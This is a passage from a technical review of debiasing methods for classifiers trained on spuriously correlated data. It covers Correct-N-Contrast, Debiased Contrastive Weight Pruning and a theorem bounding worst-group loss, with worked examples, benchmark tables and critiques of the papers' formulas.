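and the main experiments use $\lambda = 0.75$.

The next table compares Correct-N-Contrast with SupCon and BiasCon when the anchor is a waterbird on water, assuming the ERM model predicts every background correctly.

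| Other sample | SupCon | BiasCon | Correct-N-Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| waterbird on water | positive | negative | not compared |
| waterbird on land | positive | positive | positive |
| landbird on water | negative | negative | negative |
| landbird on land | negative | negative | not compared |

Correct-N-Contrast omits exactly the pairs that a network could match or tell apart by looking at the background. These include two waterbirds on water, which look alike because of the water, and a waterbird on water with a landbird on land, whose backgrounds also differ. In the remaining pairs, the background is misleading because it makes the positives look different from the anchor and the negatives look similar to it.

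### One batch of birds

Zhang and colleagues set $M$ and $N$ to 17 on Waterbirds. A batch might start with 17 waterbirds that the ERM model classifies correctly, most of them on water. One of these is the anchor. Its positives are 17 waterbirds that the model misclassifies as landbirds, mostly because they are on land, and its negatives are 17 landbirds that the model misclassifies as waterbirds.

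Correct-N-Contrast then reverses the roles. One of the waterbirds on land becomes the anchor, and the 17 waterbirds on water become its positives. Its negatives are another 17 images, of landbirds that the model classifies correctly. (The printed pseudocode applies the selection rule for negatives to the positives, apparently by mistake.) If the ERM model's predictions match the backgrounds, the batch of 68 images contains 17 from each of the four groups. An ordinary batch of 68 would contain, on average, fewer than one waterbird on land.

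The gradient formula for SupCon shows how these pairs reduce the influence of the background. In the two-coordinate representation from the earlier example, the first coordinate is now 1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, and the second is 1 for water and −1 for land. At the start of training, each of the 34 samples has a softmax share of about 1/34. Without the common factor $1/\tau$, the positives move a waterbird on water by (0.5, −0.5), and the negatives move it by the same vector, for a total of (1, −1). When the anchor is a waterbird on land, the total is (1, 1). Both anchors move toward "waterbird" in the first coordinate, and their background coordinates move toward each other.

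An encoder that has already learned the background gets a high loss. Suppose the anchor has a similarity of 0.1 to the waterbirds on land and 0.8 to the landbirds on water. At a temperature of 0.1, the loss is about 9.8, compared with 3.5 for an encoder that can't tell any of the images apart. Under SupCon, however, learning the background lowers the loss for a cow on grass from 5.3 to 4.7 in the earlier example with cows and camels.

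The lowest possible loss here is about 2.8. The encoder comes within a tiny fraction of it when all waterbirds are at one point and all landbirds are at the opposite one. Correct-N-Contrast therefore avoids BiasCon's drawback of rewarding the network for spreading out a class.

Unlike Khosla and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues use no projection head, because they argue that it could let the encoder keep the information that the loss is meant to remove. Adding one lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 88.5% to 82.4%. Removing the reversal of roles lowered it to 85.2%, and training the encoder first and then fitting a classifier to its frozen representations lowered it to 84.0%. When they kept training the encoder while fitting the classifier, the network went back to a large gap between average and worst-group accuracy, much like an ERM network.

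### Results on four benchmarks

Each cell gives worst-group accuracy, then average accuracy, in percent, as reported by Zhang and colleagues. This version of Colored MNIST has five classes, and 99.5% of its training images are bias-aligned.

| Method | Colored MNIST | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.0 / 20.1 | 62.6 / 97.3 | 47.7 / 94.9 | 58.6 / 92.1 |
| Just Train Twice | 74.5 / 90.2 | 83.8 / 89.3 | 81.5 / 88.1 | 69.3 / 91.1 |
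| Correct-N-Contrast | 77.4 / 90.9 | 88.5 / 90.9 | 88.8 / 89.9 | 68.9 / 81.7 |
| Group DRO, with group labels | 78.5 / 90.6 | 89.9 / 92.0 | 88.9 / 93.9 | 69.8 / 89.0 |

The clearest evidence for Correct-N-Contrast comes from CelebA, where it beat Just Train Twice by more than seven points and essentially matched Group DRO, though its average accuracy was four points lower than Group DRO's. On Colored MNIST, its lead over Just Train Twice was about as large as the variation between runs.

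The lead on Waterbirds is 4.7 points in this table but only 1.8 points over the 86.7% that Liu and colleagues reported for Just Train Twice. Small differences on this dataset are also somewhat suspect because it contains label errors. According to *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025), three of the species labelled as waterbirds are really landbirds.

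The exception is CivilComments, where Correct-N-Contrast did no better than Just Train Twice on the worst group and had 9.4 points lower average accuracy. The make-up of the batches may explain this. Half of every batch comes from the anchor's class and half from the other class, so half of the comments are toxic, whereas in the training data the toxic share ranges from 9% of comments that mention Christians to 31% of those that mention Black people. A classifier trained on half-toxic batches may label too many harmless comments as toxic, which would greatly reduce its average accuracy.

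The contrastive pairs may not contribute much to the worst-group result on CivilComments either. Liu and colleagues note that simply balancing the two labels does about as well as Group DRO on this dataset, and Correct-N-Contrast balances them as a side effect.

Recent papers still use these results as a baseline. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) lists the same figures for Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments, including the 81.7% average. Other methods have since done better on some datasets. *SAGE* (2026) lists a worst-group accuracy for DaC of 92.3% on Waterbirds but only 81.9% on CelebA. CHORD, from the previous section, has higher published figures than Correct-N-Contrast on Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments, although it uses the validation set for part of its training.

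The contrastive stage is also slow. On CelebA, it took 32 hours on one graphics processor, compared with three hours for the ERM model. On the much smaller Waterbirds dataset, it took less than two hours.

### How much do wrong guesses cost?

The ERM model guessed the bias attribute correctly for 94.7% of the images in Waterbirds and 84.0% in CelebA. Even at these accuracies, many of the samples it identifies as bias-conflicting may not be, because so few samples are. If the model misjudged 5.3% of the backgrounds in every Waterbirds group, it would correctly identify 53 of the 56 waterbirds on land, but it would also mistake about 56 of the roughly 1,060 waterbirds on water for waterbirds on land. Only half of the waterbirds it placed on land would really be there. In CelebA, where 6% of the blond people are men, the same calculation suggests that only a quarter of the positives for a blond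 woman would be men.

Wrong guesses weaken the method but don't reverse its effect, because the class labels are still known. A wrongly chosen positive is still a bird of the right class, and a wrongly chosen negative is still a bird of another class, so SupCon would have used these pairs too.

To measure the cost, Zhang and colleagues replaced the guesses with the true bias labels:

| Method | Colored MNIST | Waterbirds | CelebA |
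|---|---|---|---|
| Correct-N-Contrast, guessed attribute | 77.4 / 90.9 | 88.5 / 90.9 | 88.8 / 89.9 |
| Correct-N-Contrast, true attribute | 80.6 / 92.4 | 90.1 / 92.4 | 89.2 / 92.6 |
| Group DRO | 78.5 / 90.6 | 89.9 / 92.0 | 88.9 / 93.9 |

True labels raised worst-group accuracy by 3.2, 1.6 and 0.4 points. The smallest gain was on CelebA, where the guesses were less accurate than on Waterbirds, so the method evidently doesn't need very pure pairs. (Zhang and colleagues also added random errors to the labels on Colored MNIST, which hurt Correct-N-Contrast less than Just Train Twice.)

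With the same labels, Correct-N-Contrast beat Group DRO by an average of 0.9 points on the worst group. Most of that gap comes from Colored MNIST, where Group DRO's results varied by 4.5 points between runs. On the two photographic datasets, the two methods were nearly tied.

### Changing the pairs but not the loss

In the paper's most informative experiment, the sampling ablation, Zhang and colleagues kept the contrastive loss but relaxed the rules for choosing samples. Each result again gives worst-group accuracy, then average accuracy.

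| Positives | Negatives | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| same class, different prediction | different class, same prediction | 88.5 / 90.9 | 88.8 / 89.9 |
| same class, different prediction | same prediction, any class | 86.1 / 93.6 | 75.0 / 88.2 |
| same class, different prediction | different class, any prediction | 82.2 / 95.6 | 79.2 / 89.5 |
| same class, any prediction | different class, any prediction | 62.3 / 96.8 | 61.5 / 90.4 |

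The last row shows plain SupCon. On Waterbirds, its worst-group accuracy was about the same as ERM's 62.6%. On CelebA, it was 14 points higher than ERM's but 27 points lower than Correct-N-Contrast's. A contrastive loss alone is therefore not enough to remove the shortcut. SupCon also had the highest average accuracy on both datasets.

Choosing better positives made the largest difference. The second-to-last row differs from the last only in its positives, and its worst-group accuracy is 19.9 points higher on Waterbirds and 17.7 points higher on CelebA. Restricting the negatives to samples with the anchor's prediction then adds another 6.3 and 9.6 points. The two gains might be different if the negatives were changed first, but the ablation has no run with SupCon's positives and the stricter negatives.

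The version with negatives of any class is odd because most of its negatives belong to the anchor's own class. Among the birds that a background-based model classifies as waterbirds, about 85% are waterbirds. This version therefore pushes similar examples of the same class apart, as BiasCon does, and relies on the cross-entropy to keep each class together. It worked fairly well on Waterbirds. On CelebA, it did worse than the version with negatives of any prediction, though its results there varied by 5.9 points between runs.

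### Changing the loss but not the pairs

In the reverse experiment, Zhang and colleagues kept the pairs but replaced the contrastive loss with the plain distance between the anchor and its positives, which ignores the negatives. The published table lists a higher worst-group accuracy than average accuracy for this version on both datasets, which is impossible. The two columns are probably swapped, since the paper reports that the contrastive loss did better on both measures. If so, worst-group accuracy was 82.3% on both Waterbirds and CelebA, 20 points above SupCon and about six points below the full method. Most of the benefit seems to come from well-chosen positives, even without a contrastive loss, and most of the rest from well-chosen negatives.

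Correct-N-Contrast's way of assembling batches helped a rival method, Predictive Group Invariance (PGI). PGI infers groups from an ERM model and trains a network to predict similar class probabilities across the groups within a class. Its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 51.0% with ordinary batches and 79.5% when Zhang and colleagues assembled the batches as they did for Correct-N-Contrast.

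Matching samples across backgrounds without regard to class was much less successful. Zhang and colleagues tried an older method, domain-adversarial training, which trains an encoder so that a second network can't predict an image's inferred background from its representation. Its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 37.4%, well below ERM's. They suggest that a network can make the representations of different backgrounds similar overall while still using the background to distinguish the classes.

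These experiments suggest that the choice of samples matters more than the form of the loss, but they don't isolate the effect of the pairs. Changing the pairs also changes the images in the batch, which the cross-entropy loss uses too. If the guesses are accurate, a Correct-N-Contrast batch contains equal numbers from all four groups of birds, so even training with cross-entropy alone would do little to make the model rely on the background. SupCon's batches in the ablation lack that balance.

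The results at different mixing weights suggest that this balance matters a good deal. On Colored MNIST, worst-group accuracy was 77.4% with $\lambda = 0.8$ and still 70.4% with $\lambda = 0.2$, when the contrastive loss had only a fifth of the weight. ERM scored 0% on the same data. A run with $\lambda = 0$ would show how much the balanced batches achieve without the contrastive loss, but the published comparison goes no lower than 0.2.

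## How can one loss pull bias-conflicting samples in and push bias-aligned samples apart?

Debiased Contrastive Weight Pruning (DCWP), by Park and colleagues, uses a contrastive loss with two terms. The pull term draws each bias-conflicting sample toward the rest of its class. The spread term draws each bias-aligned sample toward the bias-conflicting samples of its class and pushes it away from other bias-aligned samples, including those of its own class. Correct-N-Contrast never compares two bias-aligned samples of the same class, although a strongly biased dataset consists almost entirely of bias-aligned samples. DCWP uses its loss first to choose which weights of a biased network to delete, and then to retrain the remaining ones.

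### The two terms

Let $S_c$ be the training samples that DCWP's bias-capturing model marks as bias-conflicting, $S_a$ the remaining samples, which are treated as bias-aligned, and $S$ the union of the two sets. The examples below assume that every sample is in the correct set.

Both terms use the same formula, which takes a set of anchors $V$ and a set $V^+$ from which the positives come:

$$\ell(V, V^+) = -\sum_{i \in V} \frac{1}{|V^+_i|} \sum_{p \in V^+_i} \log \frac{\exp(z_i^\top z_p/\tau)}{\sum_{a \in V,\, a \ne i} \exp(z_i^\top z_a/\tau)}.$$

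Here $V^+_i$ contains the samples in $V^+$ that have the anchor's class, apart from the anchor itself. The debiased alignment loss is

$$L_{\text{align}} = \ell(S_c, S) + \ell(S_a, S_c).$$

| Term | Anchors | Positives | Denominator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull term, $\ell(S_c, S)$ | conflicting samples | all samples of the anchor's class | other conflicting samples, of any class |
| Spread term, $\ell(S_a, S_c)$ | aligned samples | conflicting samples of the anchor's class | other aligned samples, of any class |

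### A worked example of the spread term

Suppose the anchor is a cow on grass and the batch has three other animals: a second cow on grass with a similarity of 0.9 to the anchor, a cow on sand with 0.1, and a camel on sand with 0. The paper doesn't state its temperature. At a temperature of 0.1, which Khosla and colleagues use for SupCon, the exponentials of similarity divided by temperature are $e^9 \approx 8103$, $e^1 \approx 2.7$ and $e^0 = 1$.

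The denominator includes only the aligned animals, the second cow on grass and the camel on sand, so it is about 8,104. The loss for this anchor is about 8.0. The next table shows how strongly each animal acts on the anchor, leaving out the common factor $1/\tau$.

| Other animal | Similarity | Spread term | Spread term with SupCon's denominator | SupCon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | 0.9 | push of 0.99988 | push of 0.99954 | push of 0.49954 |
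| Cow on sand | 0.1 | pull of 1 | pull of 0.99966 | pull of 0.49966 |
| Camel on sand | 0 | push of 0.00012 | push of 0.00012 | push of 0.00012 |

About 99.99% of the push comes from the other cow on grass. The camel hardly matters because it is already far away.

SupCon also pushes the two cows on grass apart in this example, but only because the batch is so small. In the earlier example with 99 cows on grass, their combined push on the anchor was about 0.006 under SupCon, whereas it would be 0.9999 under the spread term.

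For an aligned anchor, the spread term works almost exactly like BiasCon, which also treats same-bias classmates as negatives. The losses differ more when the anchor is a cow on sand, because BiasCon treats other cows on sand as negatives, while the pull term includes them among the positives.

### The unusual denominators

SupCon's denominator contains every other sample in the batch. In Park and colleagues' published formula, the denominator contains only samples from the anchor set, so most positives are missing from it. The fraction is no longer a softmax share, and the loss can fall below zero. A positive outside the denominator also pulls with its full weight, however close it already is to the anchor.

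A bigger consequence is that some pairs drop out of the loss altogether:

| Pair | Effect of the published formula |
|---|---|
| Cow on grass and cow on sand | pull, in both terms |
| Two cows on grass | push |
| Cow on grass and camel on sand | push |
| Cow on sand and camel on grass | push |
| Cow on grass and camel on grass | not compared |
| Cow on sand and camel on sand | not compared |

The last two rows are the pairs that Correct-N-Contrast uses as negatives.

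The omission matters most for the pull term. Suppose the anchor is a cow on sand, and the encoder still relies mainly on the background:

| Other animal | Similarity | Pull term as published | Pull term with SupCon's denominator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | 0.1 | pull of 1 | pull of 0.9991 |
| Camel on sand | 0.8 | not compared | push of 0.9988 |
| Camel on grass | 0 | push of 1 | push of 0.0003 |

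With SupCon's denominator, nearly all the push comes from the camel on sand, which the network confuses with the cow. The published formula instead gets all of the push from the camel on grass, which is already far from the cow.

The smaller denominator can make positives repel the anchor, as negatives do. Suppose a batch contains 100 cows on grass, 100 camels on sand, five cows on sand and five camels on grass, all equally similar to one another. If the anchor is a cow on sand, each of the other four cows on sand is one of 104 positives and one of nine samples in the denominator. Its weight is $1/104 - 1/9 \approx -0.10$, so it pushes the anchor away. With SupCon's denominator of 209 samples, it would pull the anchor closer with a weight of about 0.005. The effect shrinks as the share of conflicting samples in the batch grows.

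The paper attributes its formula to Khosla and colleagues and gives no reason for the smaller denominator, so this may be a notation error rather than a deliberate change. The spread term behaves nearly the same with either denominator.

### Why the class does not fall apart

The loss pushes cows on grass away from each other, but it also pulls them all toward the same few cows on sand. These shared targets keep the class in one region of the sphere, so the model can still recognize cows.

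How far the class spreads can be estimated for a single target. Suppose $n$ cows on grass each have similarity $s$ to one cow on sand and are otherwise spread evenly around it in a space with many dimensions. Any two of them then have a similarity of about $s^2$. If the camels are far enough away to ignore, the spread term for each anchor is approximately

$$-\frac{s}{\tau} + \log n + \frac{s^2}{\tau}.$$

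This is lowest at $s = 1/2$, whatever the temperature. Each cow on grass is then 60 degrees from the cow on sand and about 76 degrees from the other cows on grass, so the cows still form a loose cluster.

Suppose the camels on sand are arranged in the same way around a camel on grass at the opposite pole. Every cow has a similarity of 0.5 to the cow target and −0.5 to the camel target, and every camel has the reverse. A linear classifier can separate the two classes perfectly even though neither class is compact. The pull term helps produce this arrangement by driving the two targets apart.

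The contrastive loss doesn't have to separate the classes by itself, because Park and colleagues combine it with a weighted cross-entropy:

$$L_{\text{WCE}} = \frac{\lambda_{\text{up}}}{|S_c|}\sum_{i \in S_c} \ell_{\text{CE}}(x_i, y_i) + \frac{1}{|S_a|}\sum_{i \in S_a} \ell_{\text{CE}}(x_i, y_i).$$

The full loss is $L_{\text{WCE}} + \lambda_{\text{align}} L_{\text{align}}$. As with BiasCon, the cross-entropy keeps the classes separable. The factor $\lambda_{\text{up}}$ increases the loss for mistakes on conflicting samples, so a network that used only the background would classify the cows on grass correctly but incur a large loss on the cows on sand.

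In all experiments $\lambda_{\text{align}}$ is 0.05. This value doesn't show how much influence the contrastive loss has, since the published formula sums that loss over the anchors but averages the cross-entropy terms.

The weight $\lambda_{\text{up}}$ is 80 while the network is being pruned. Read literally, the formula gives the conflicting samples 80 times the total weight of the aligned ones. Park and colleagues say they implement the weight by oversampling. If conflicting samples are 1% of the training data and each appears 80 times as often as an aligned one, they make up about 45% of the draws, or nearly half.

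### Why aligned samples serve as negatives

Park and colleagues justify their choice of negatives by pointing out that the ones Correct-N-Contrast uses are very rare in a strongly biased dataset. When 0.5% of the images in their Colored MNIST are bias-conflicting, the training set has 249 conflicting images and 54,751 aligned ones. If the unusual colours are evenly distributed, only about 25 images of other digits share the usual colour of a given digit. The spread term, by contrast, can use any aligned image as a negative, whatever its class.

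In the earlier batch with 99 other cows on grass and one camel on grass, the camel would account for only about 0.4% of the push even with SupCon's denominator. Leaving the camel out of the spread term therefore changes little, unless the batches are built to contain more such animals, as they are in Correct-N-Contrast.

But the network can separate the abundant negatives without learning about the animals. Telling a cow on grass from a camel on grass requires some knowledge of the animals, while two cows on grass can move apart because of differences in pose, lighting or anything else that varies between photographs. Separating them breaks up a cluster based on grass, but the network still has to learn what a cow is from the bias-conflicting samples and the cross-entropy loss.

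Positives are also scarce. The spread term pulls thousands of images of each digit toward about 25 conflicting ones, so the network could learn features peculiar to those 25. Like BiasCon, the spread term also needs positives in the batch, and most anchors in an ordinary batch would have none. *SpurCon* similarly reports that its weighted loss works best when each batch contains every type of positive pair.

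### From the loss to a smaller network

Pruning means deleting weights from a network. It usually serves to make the network smaller and faster, but DCWP uses it to remove the connections that carry the bias attribute. The procedure has four steps:

1. Train a bias-capturing model and use its errors to divide the training data into $S_c$ and $S_a$.
2. Train the main network on the biased data in the ordinary way, then freeze its weights.
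3. Learn a number $\theta$ for each weight that sets the probability of keeping it, $1/(1 + e^{-\theta})$.
4. Delete every weight whose probability is one half or less, and fine-tune the rest with the same two losses.

In the third step, every $\theta$ starts at 1.5, so the network initially keeps each weight with a probability of about 0.82. Each of the 2,000 training iterations draws a random mask that switches some weights off, computes the full loss with the remaining ones and adjusts the probabilities. The Gumbel-softmax trick, a smooth approximation of the random draws, makes it possible to compute gradients. A small penalty on $|\theta|$ moves the probabilities toward one half, the cutoff for deletion.

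Park and colleagues argue that the network is unlikely to memorize the conflicting samples during pruning, because the mask changes at every iteration and the weights are fixed. The argument doesn't cover the fine-tuning that follows, which updates the weights.

### The theory behind the pruning

The case for pruning with extra conflicting samples rests on the linear model from the first section, in which one input always equals the label and $D$ others each match it with probability $p$. Let $\pi_0$ be the probability of keeping the weight on the reliable input, $\pi_i$ the probability of keeping the weight on unreliable input $i$, and $\alpha_i$ the ratio of that weight to the reliable one. Park and colleagues prove that the training error is at most

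$$2\exp\left(-\frac{2\big(\pi_0 + (2p-1)\sum_i \alpha_i \pi_i\big)^2}{1 + 4\sum_i \alpha_i^2}\right).$$

On biased data, keeping the unreliable weights lowers this bound, so pruning by training error tends to preserve them. On unbiased test data, $p$ is one half and the sum disappears, so the unreliable weights no longer help.

Adding samples whose unreliable inputs all contradict the label reduces the benefit of keeping those weights. If such samples make up a share $\phi$ of the data, the factor $2p - 1$ becomes $2p(1-\phi) - 1$, which is zero when $\phi = 1 - 1/(2p)$, or about 47% for $p = 0.95$.

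The theorem supports the general idea of balancing the data, but it is weak evidence for pruning. With 15 unreliable inputs whose weights equal the reliable one, the bound on the test error is about 1.9, and an error rate can't exceed 1 anyway. The test bound also stays the same if the mask removes all the unreliable inputs, although the classifier would then make no mistakes. (A separate calculation about cosine similarities motivates the alignment loss.)

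There is some direct evidence that pruning alone changes the representations. Park and colleagues plotted test images of coloured digits in two dimensions before and after deleting weights. The representations clustered by colour before pruning and by digit afterwards, even though the surviving weights had not changed. Such plots can distort distances, so they illustrate the effect but do not measure it.

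### Results on digits, objects and faces

The next table gives unbiased accuracy on Colored MNIST and Corrupted CIFAR-10. For BFFHQ, it gives accuracy on only the bias-conflicting images. DisEnt is an earlier method that recombines class and bias features from different images. EnD is the only method in the table that uses bias labels.

| Dataset and share of conflicting images | ERM | Learning from Failure | DisEnt | EnD | DCWP |
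|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST, 0.5% | 62.4% | 83.7% | 86.7% | 84.3% | 93.4% |
| Colored MNIST, 1% | 81.7% | 88.4% | 93.2% | 95.0% | 96.0% |
| Colored MNIST, 5% | 95.2% | 94.9% | 96.8% | 98.0% | 98.0% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10, 0.5% | 22.0% | 27.0% | 27.9% | 23.9% | 35.9% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10, 1% | 28.0% | 31.4% | 34.6% | 27.6% | 41.6% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10, 5% | 45.7% | 46.2% | 49.2% | 43.7% | 56.2% |
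| BFFHQ, 0.5% | 52.3% | 56.5% | 55.5% | 59.8% | 60.4% |

DCWP matched or beat the best rival in every row of the table. Its most convincing gains are on Corrupted CIFAR-10, where it led the next method by seven to eight points at each level of bias. On Colored MNIST, its lead over EnD disappeared as the bias became weaker. Park and colleagues used the official code for Learning from Failure and DisEnt but wrote their own version of EnD, so the comparison with EnD may be less reliable.

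The mining procedure also differed between datasets. For Corrupted CIFAR-10, Park and colleagues used the epoch-averaging method of Zhao and colleagues, so the high precision on that dataset is not due to GCE alone.

On BFFHQ, the network still relied heavily on gender. In this two-class task, it classified 98.9% of the bias-aligned faces correctly, but only 60.4% of the conflicting ones. *Diffusing DeBias* (2025), which uses synthetic images to amplify the bias in an auxiliary model, reports a much higher accuracy of 74.7% on the conflicting faces.

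Pruning with ordinary cross-entropy didn't remove the shortcut. Park and colleagues tested an older method that learns masks with this loss, and at 0.5% conflicting images it reached 61.0% on Colored MNIST, slightly below ERM. DCWP's results therefore depend on the extra weight on conflicting samples and the alignment loss.

The smaller networks lost little accuracy on unbiased data. On ordinary CIFAR-10, DCWP deleted 92.4% of the weights and reached 86.3% accuracy, compared with 86.8% for the full network. A standard pruning method that deleted 90% reached 85.6%. On Corrupted CIFAR-10 with 5% conflicting images, DCWP's accuracy in the same comparison was 60.2%, four points higher than in the main results for that level of bias.

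A newer pruning method reaches accuracy similar to DCWP's without a contrastive loss. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (De Moura Matos, Sad Saoud and colleagues, 2026) deletes whole filters and neurons instead of single weights. It uses a reweighted cross-entropy and a term that makes the bias attribute harder to predict. On Corrupted CIFAR-10 with 0.5%, 1% and 5% conflicting images, its networks reached 34.2%, 42.4% and 57.2% after fine-tuning, compared with 35.9%, 41.6% and 56.2% for DCWP. But the newer method had the true bias labels, so these results don't show that DCWP would be as accurate without its contrastive loss.

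De Moura Matos and colleagues found that pruning without fine-tuning gave 21.9% accuracy at the strongest bias, no better than the original network's 22.0%. When 5% of the images were bias-conflicting, pruning alone raised accuracy from 47.2% to 55.4%. Pruning can therefore uncover a less biased network when the bias is moderate, but with very few conflicting samples the remaining weights may need to change too.

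### What each part contributes

Park and colleagues removed parts of DCWP in turn on Colored MNIST with 1% conflicting images:

| Weighted cross-entropy | Alignment loss | Pruning | Unbiased accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | 43.1% |
| only to learn the mask | no | yes | 50.3% |
| yes | no | no | 73.2% |
| yes | yes | no | 79.3% |
| yes | no | yes | 84.8% |
| yes | yes | yes | 88.0% |

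Giving more weight to the conflicting samples made the largest difference, 30.1 points without pruning or the alignment loss. Pruning then added 11.6 points without the alignment loss and 8.7 points with it. The alignment loss added 6.1 points without pruning and 3.2 points with it. Each added less when combined with the other, perhaps because both reduce the influence of colour on the representation.

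De Moura Matos and colleagues also found that reweighting matters most in their method. On Biased MNIST with 99% bias-aligned images, reweighting raised accuracy from 91.9% to 96.0%, and adding their term against the bias attribute raised it by only another 0.1 points.

The alignment loss can help both when the mask is learned and when the remaining weights are fine-tuned. An earlier version of the ablation includes runs that trained the bias-capturing model with ordinary cross-entropy instead of GCE. With pruning and oversampling, accuracy was 74.8% without the alignment loss, 75.2% with it only in fine-tuning, and 76.5% with it in both stages. The total gain of 1.7 points is about half the gain with GCE.

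These figures exaggerate how much DCWP improves on well-tuned ordinary training (ERM). For the ablation, Park and colleagues deliberately used stochastic gradient descent, which gave a weaker baseline than the Adam optimizer in their main experiments. At the same level of bias, ERM reached 43.1% in the ablation and 81.7% in the main results. The full method gained 44.9 points over ERM in the ablation but only 14.3 in the main results. The main results include no separate figure for the alignment loss.

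The ablation also tests the alignment loss only as a whole, so it can't show whether the benefit comes from pulling bias-conflicting samples in, pushing bias-aligned samples apart, or both.

Another experiment reset the surviving weights to their initial values before retraining, as is common in pruning research, but this limited the improvement. Fine-tuning the weights without resetting them raised accuracy within a few iterations, so the biased network evidently contained features useful for recognizing digits.

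### CelebA without pruning

The results on CelebA's blond-hair task show how much DCWP depends on pruning.

| Method | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 47.0% | 97.8% |
| DisEnt | 65.3% | 67.9% |
| DCWP without pruning | 67.9% | 95.9% |
| Just Train Twice | 76.8% | 94.0% |
| DCWP | 79.3% | 94.5% |

Without pruning, the weighted cross-entropy and the alignment loss together raised worst-group accuracy by 20.8 points over ERM, but left it 8.9 points below that of Just Train Twice, a much simpler method. Pruning added 11.5 points and put DCWP 2.5 points ahead of Just Train Twice. The comparison doesn't show how much the alignment loss contributed on these photographs, because it has no version without that loss.

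The figures are also not comparable with most published CelebA results, because Park and colleagues used Hong and Yang's reduced version of the data. The group behind a "worst-group" figure can differ between papers too. *DeNetDM* (2024), another paper on debiasing without bias labels, reports worst-group accuracy on CelebA for non-blond women rather than blond men.

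## Why should aligning minority samples with their class reduce shortcut reliance?

EnD, BiasCon, Correct-N-Contrast and DCWP all pull together the representations of same-class samples with different bias attributes. The argument for this is that a classifier's final layer receives only the encoder's representation of a photograph. If the encoder maps a cow on grass and a cow on sand to the same vector, the final layer has to give them the same scores, so it can't get one right and the other wrong.

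Real encoders only bring such vectors closer together. A linear layer gives similar scores to similar vectors, so the losses of the two groups should still be similar. Zhang and colleagues formalized this intuition as a theorem.

### The alignment theorem

Take two groups of the same class, such as cows on grass and cows on sand, and let $G$ and $G'$ be the samples from each. The alignment gap between them is the average distance over all pairs:

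$$A(G, G') = \frac{1}{|G|\,|G'|}\sum_{x \in G}\sum_{x' \in G'} \lVert f_{\text{enc}}(x) - f_{\text{enc}}(x')\rVert.$$

If a class $y$ has more than two groups, $A_y$ is the largest gap between any two of them. The theorem makes three assumptions: the final layer multiplies the length of a vector by at most $B$, the loss changes by at most $C_1$ for each unit by which the class scores change, and the loss always lies between 0 and $C_2$. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

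$$L_{\text{wg}}(y) - L_{\text{avg}}(y) \;\le\; B\,C_1 A_y + C_2 \max_g \sqrt{\frac{8\log(k/\delta)}{n_g}}.$$

Here $L_{\text{wg}}(y)$ is the expected loss on new samples from the worst group of the class, $L_{\text{avg}}(y)$ is the expected loss over the whole class, $k$ is the number of groups in the class, and $n_g$ is the number of samples in group $g$. The proof has four steps:

1. The average loss on a group's samples is close to the expected loss on new ones. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of bounded quantities, limits the difference to $C_2\sqrt{2\log(k/\delta)/n_g}$ for all $k$ groups at once.
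2. The difference between the average losses of two groups equals the average difference over all pairs with one sample from each group.
3. In each pair, the class scores differ by at most $B$ times the distance between the representations, and the losses by at most $C_1$ times that. Averaging over the pairs gives $B\,C_1 A_y$.
4. The errors from the first step, one for each group, add up to at most twice the larger one, which is the second term of the bound. No two groups of the class can then differ by more than the whole bound. Neither can the worst group and the class average, which is a weighted mean of the groups.

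Cross-entropy has no upper limit, so the theorem covers it only if something limits the class scores.

### The bound with real group sizes

With two groups, 95% confidence and a loss between 0 and 1, the second term is about $\sqrt{29.5/n_g}$ for the smaller group. Sagawa and colleagues and *Mind the GAP* (2024) both report that the smallest group has 56 images in Waterbirds (waterbirds on land) and 1,387 in CelebA (blond men).

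| Class | Smaller group | Training samples | Second term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | on land | 56 | 0.73 |
| Landbirds | on water | 184 | 0.40 |
| Blond people | men | 1,387 | 0.15 |
| People who are not blond | men | 66,874 | 0.02 |

For waterbirds, the bound is nearly uninformative. Its second term alone is 0.73, and a loss between 0 and 1 can't exceed its average by more than 1 anyway. The ERM network of Liu and colleagues classified 72.6% of waterbirds on land correctly, compared with about 95% of all waterbirds when weighted by the training proportions. The second term is therefore more than three times the actual gap in error rate, which was about 0.23. Reducing that term to 0.1 would take about 2,950 samples from the smaller group.

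For blond people, the second term is small enough for the alignment gap to matter. If an encoder closed the gap completely, the expected loss for blond men could exceed the average for all blond people by at most 0.15.

The bound is loose partly because the proof uses larger constants than it needs. Applying Hoeffding's inequality as tightly as possible and adding the two groups' errors separately reduces the second term from 0.73 to about 0.24 for waterbirds and from 0.15 to about 0.05 for blond people.

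The first step of the proof has a more serious limitation. Hoeffding's inequality requires a network that does not depend on the samples, but a trained network has been fitted to its training samples. Sagawa and colleagues' ERM network classified at least 99.9% of the CelebA training images correctly in every group, but only 41.1% of the test images in the worst group. The first step would allow training and test accuracy to differ by about 7 percentage points for a group of 1,387 images, and by less for a larger group, but they differed by almost 59 points.

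The theorem therefore needs samples the network hasn't trained on. Zhang and colleagues measured their representations on test images. But the CelebA test set contains only 180 blond men, and with so few samples the second term rises from 0.15 to 0.40.

### What a small gap does not guarantee

The theorem limits how far the worst group's loss can exceed the class average, so it is useful only if the average loss is low. An encoder that mapped every cow and every camel to the same vector would have an alignment gap of zero. With two classes and balanced data, the lowest loss the final layer could then reach is 0.693 for every group, the same as a model that has learned nothing. Pulling samples together doesn't prevent this, so the loss also needs negatives from other classes or a cross-entropy term.

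The loss must also be averaged within the class, since the average over the whole dataset can be low even when the loss in a rare class is high. Zhang and colleagues extend the theorem to all classes by dividing the overall average loss by the share of the rarest class. Waterbirds make up 23% of their training set, so the average loss is multiplied by 4.3. Blond people make up 15% of CelebA, so the factor there is 6.7.

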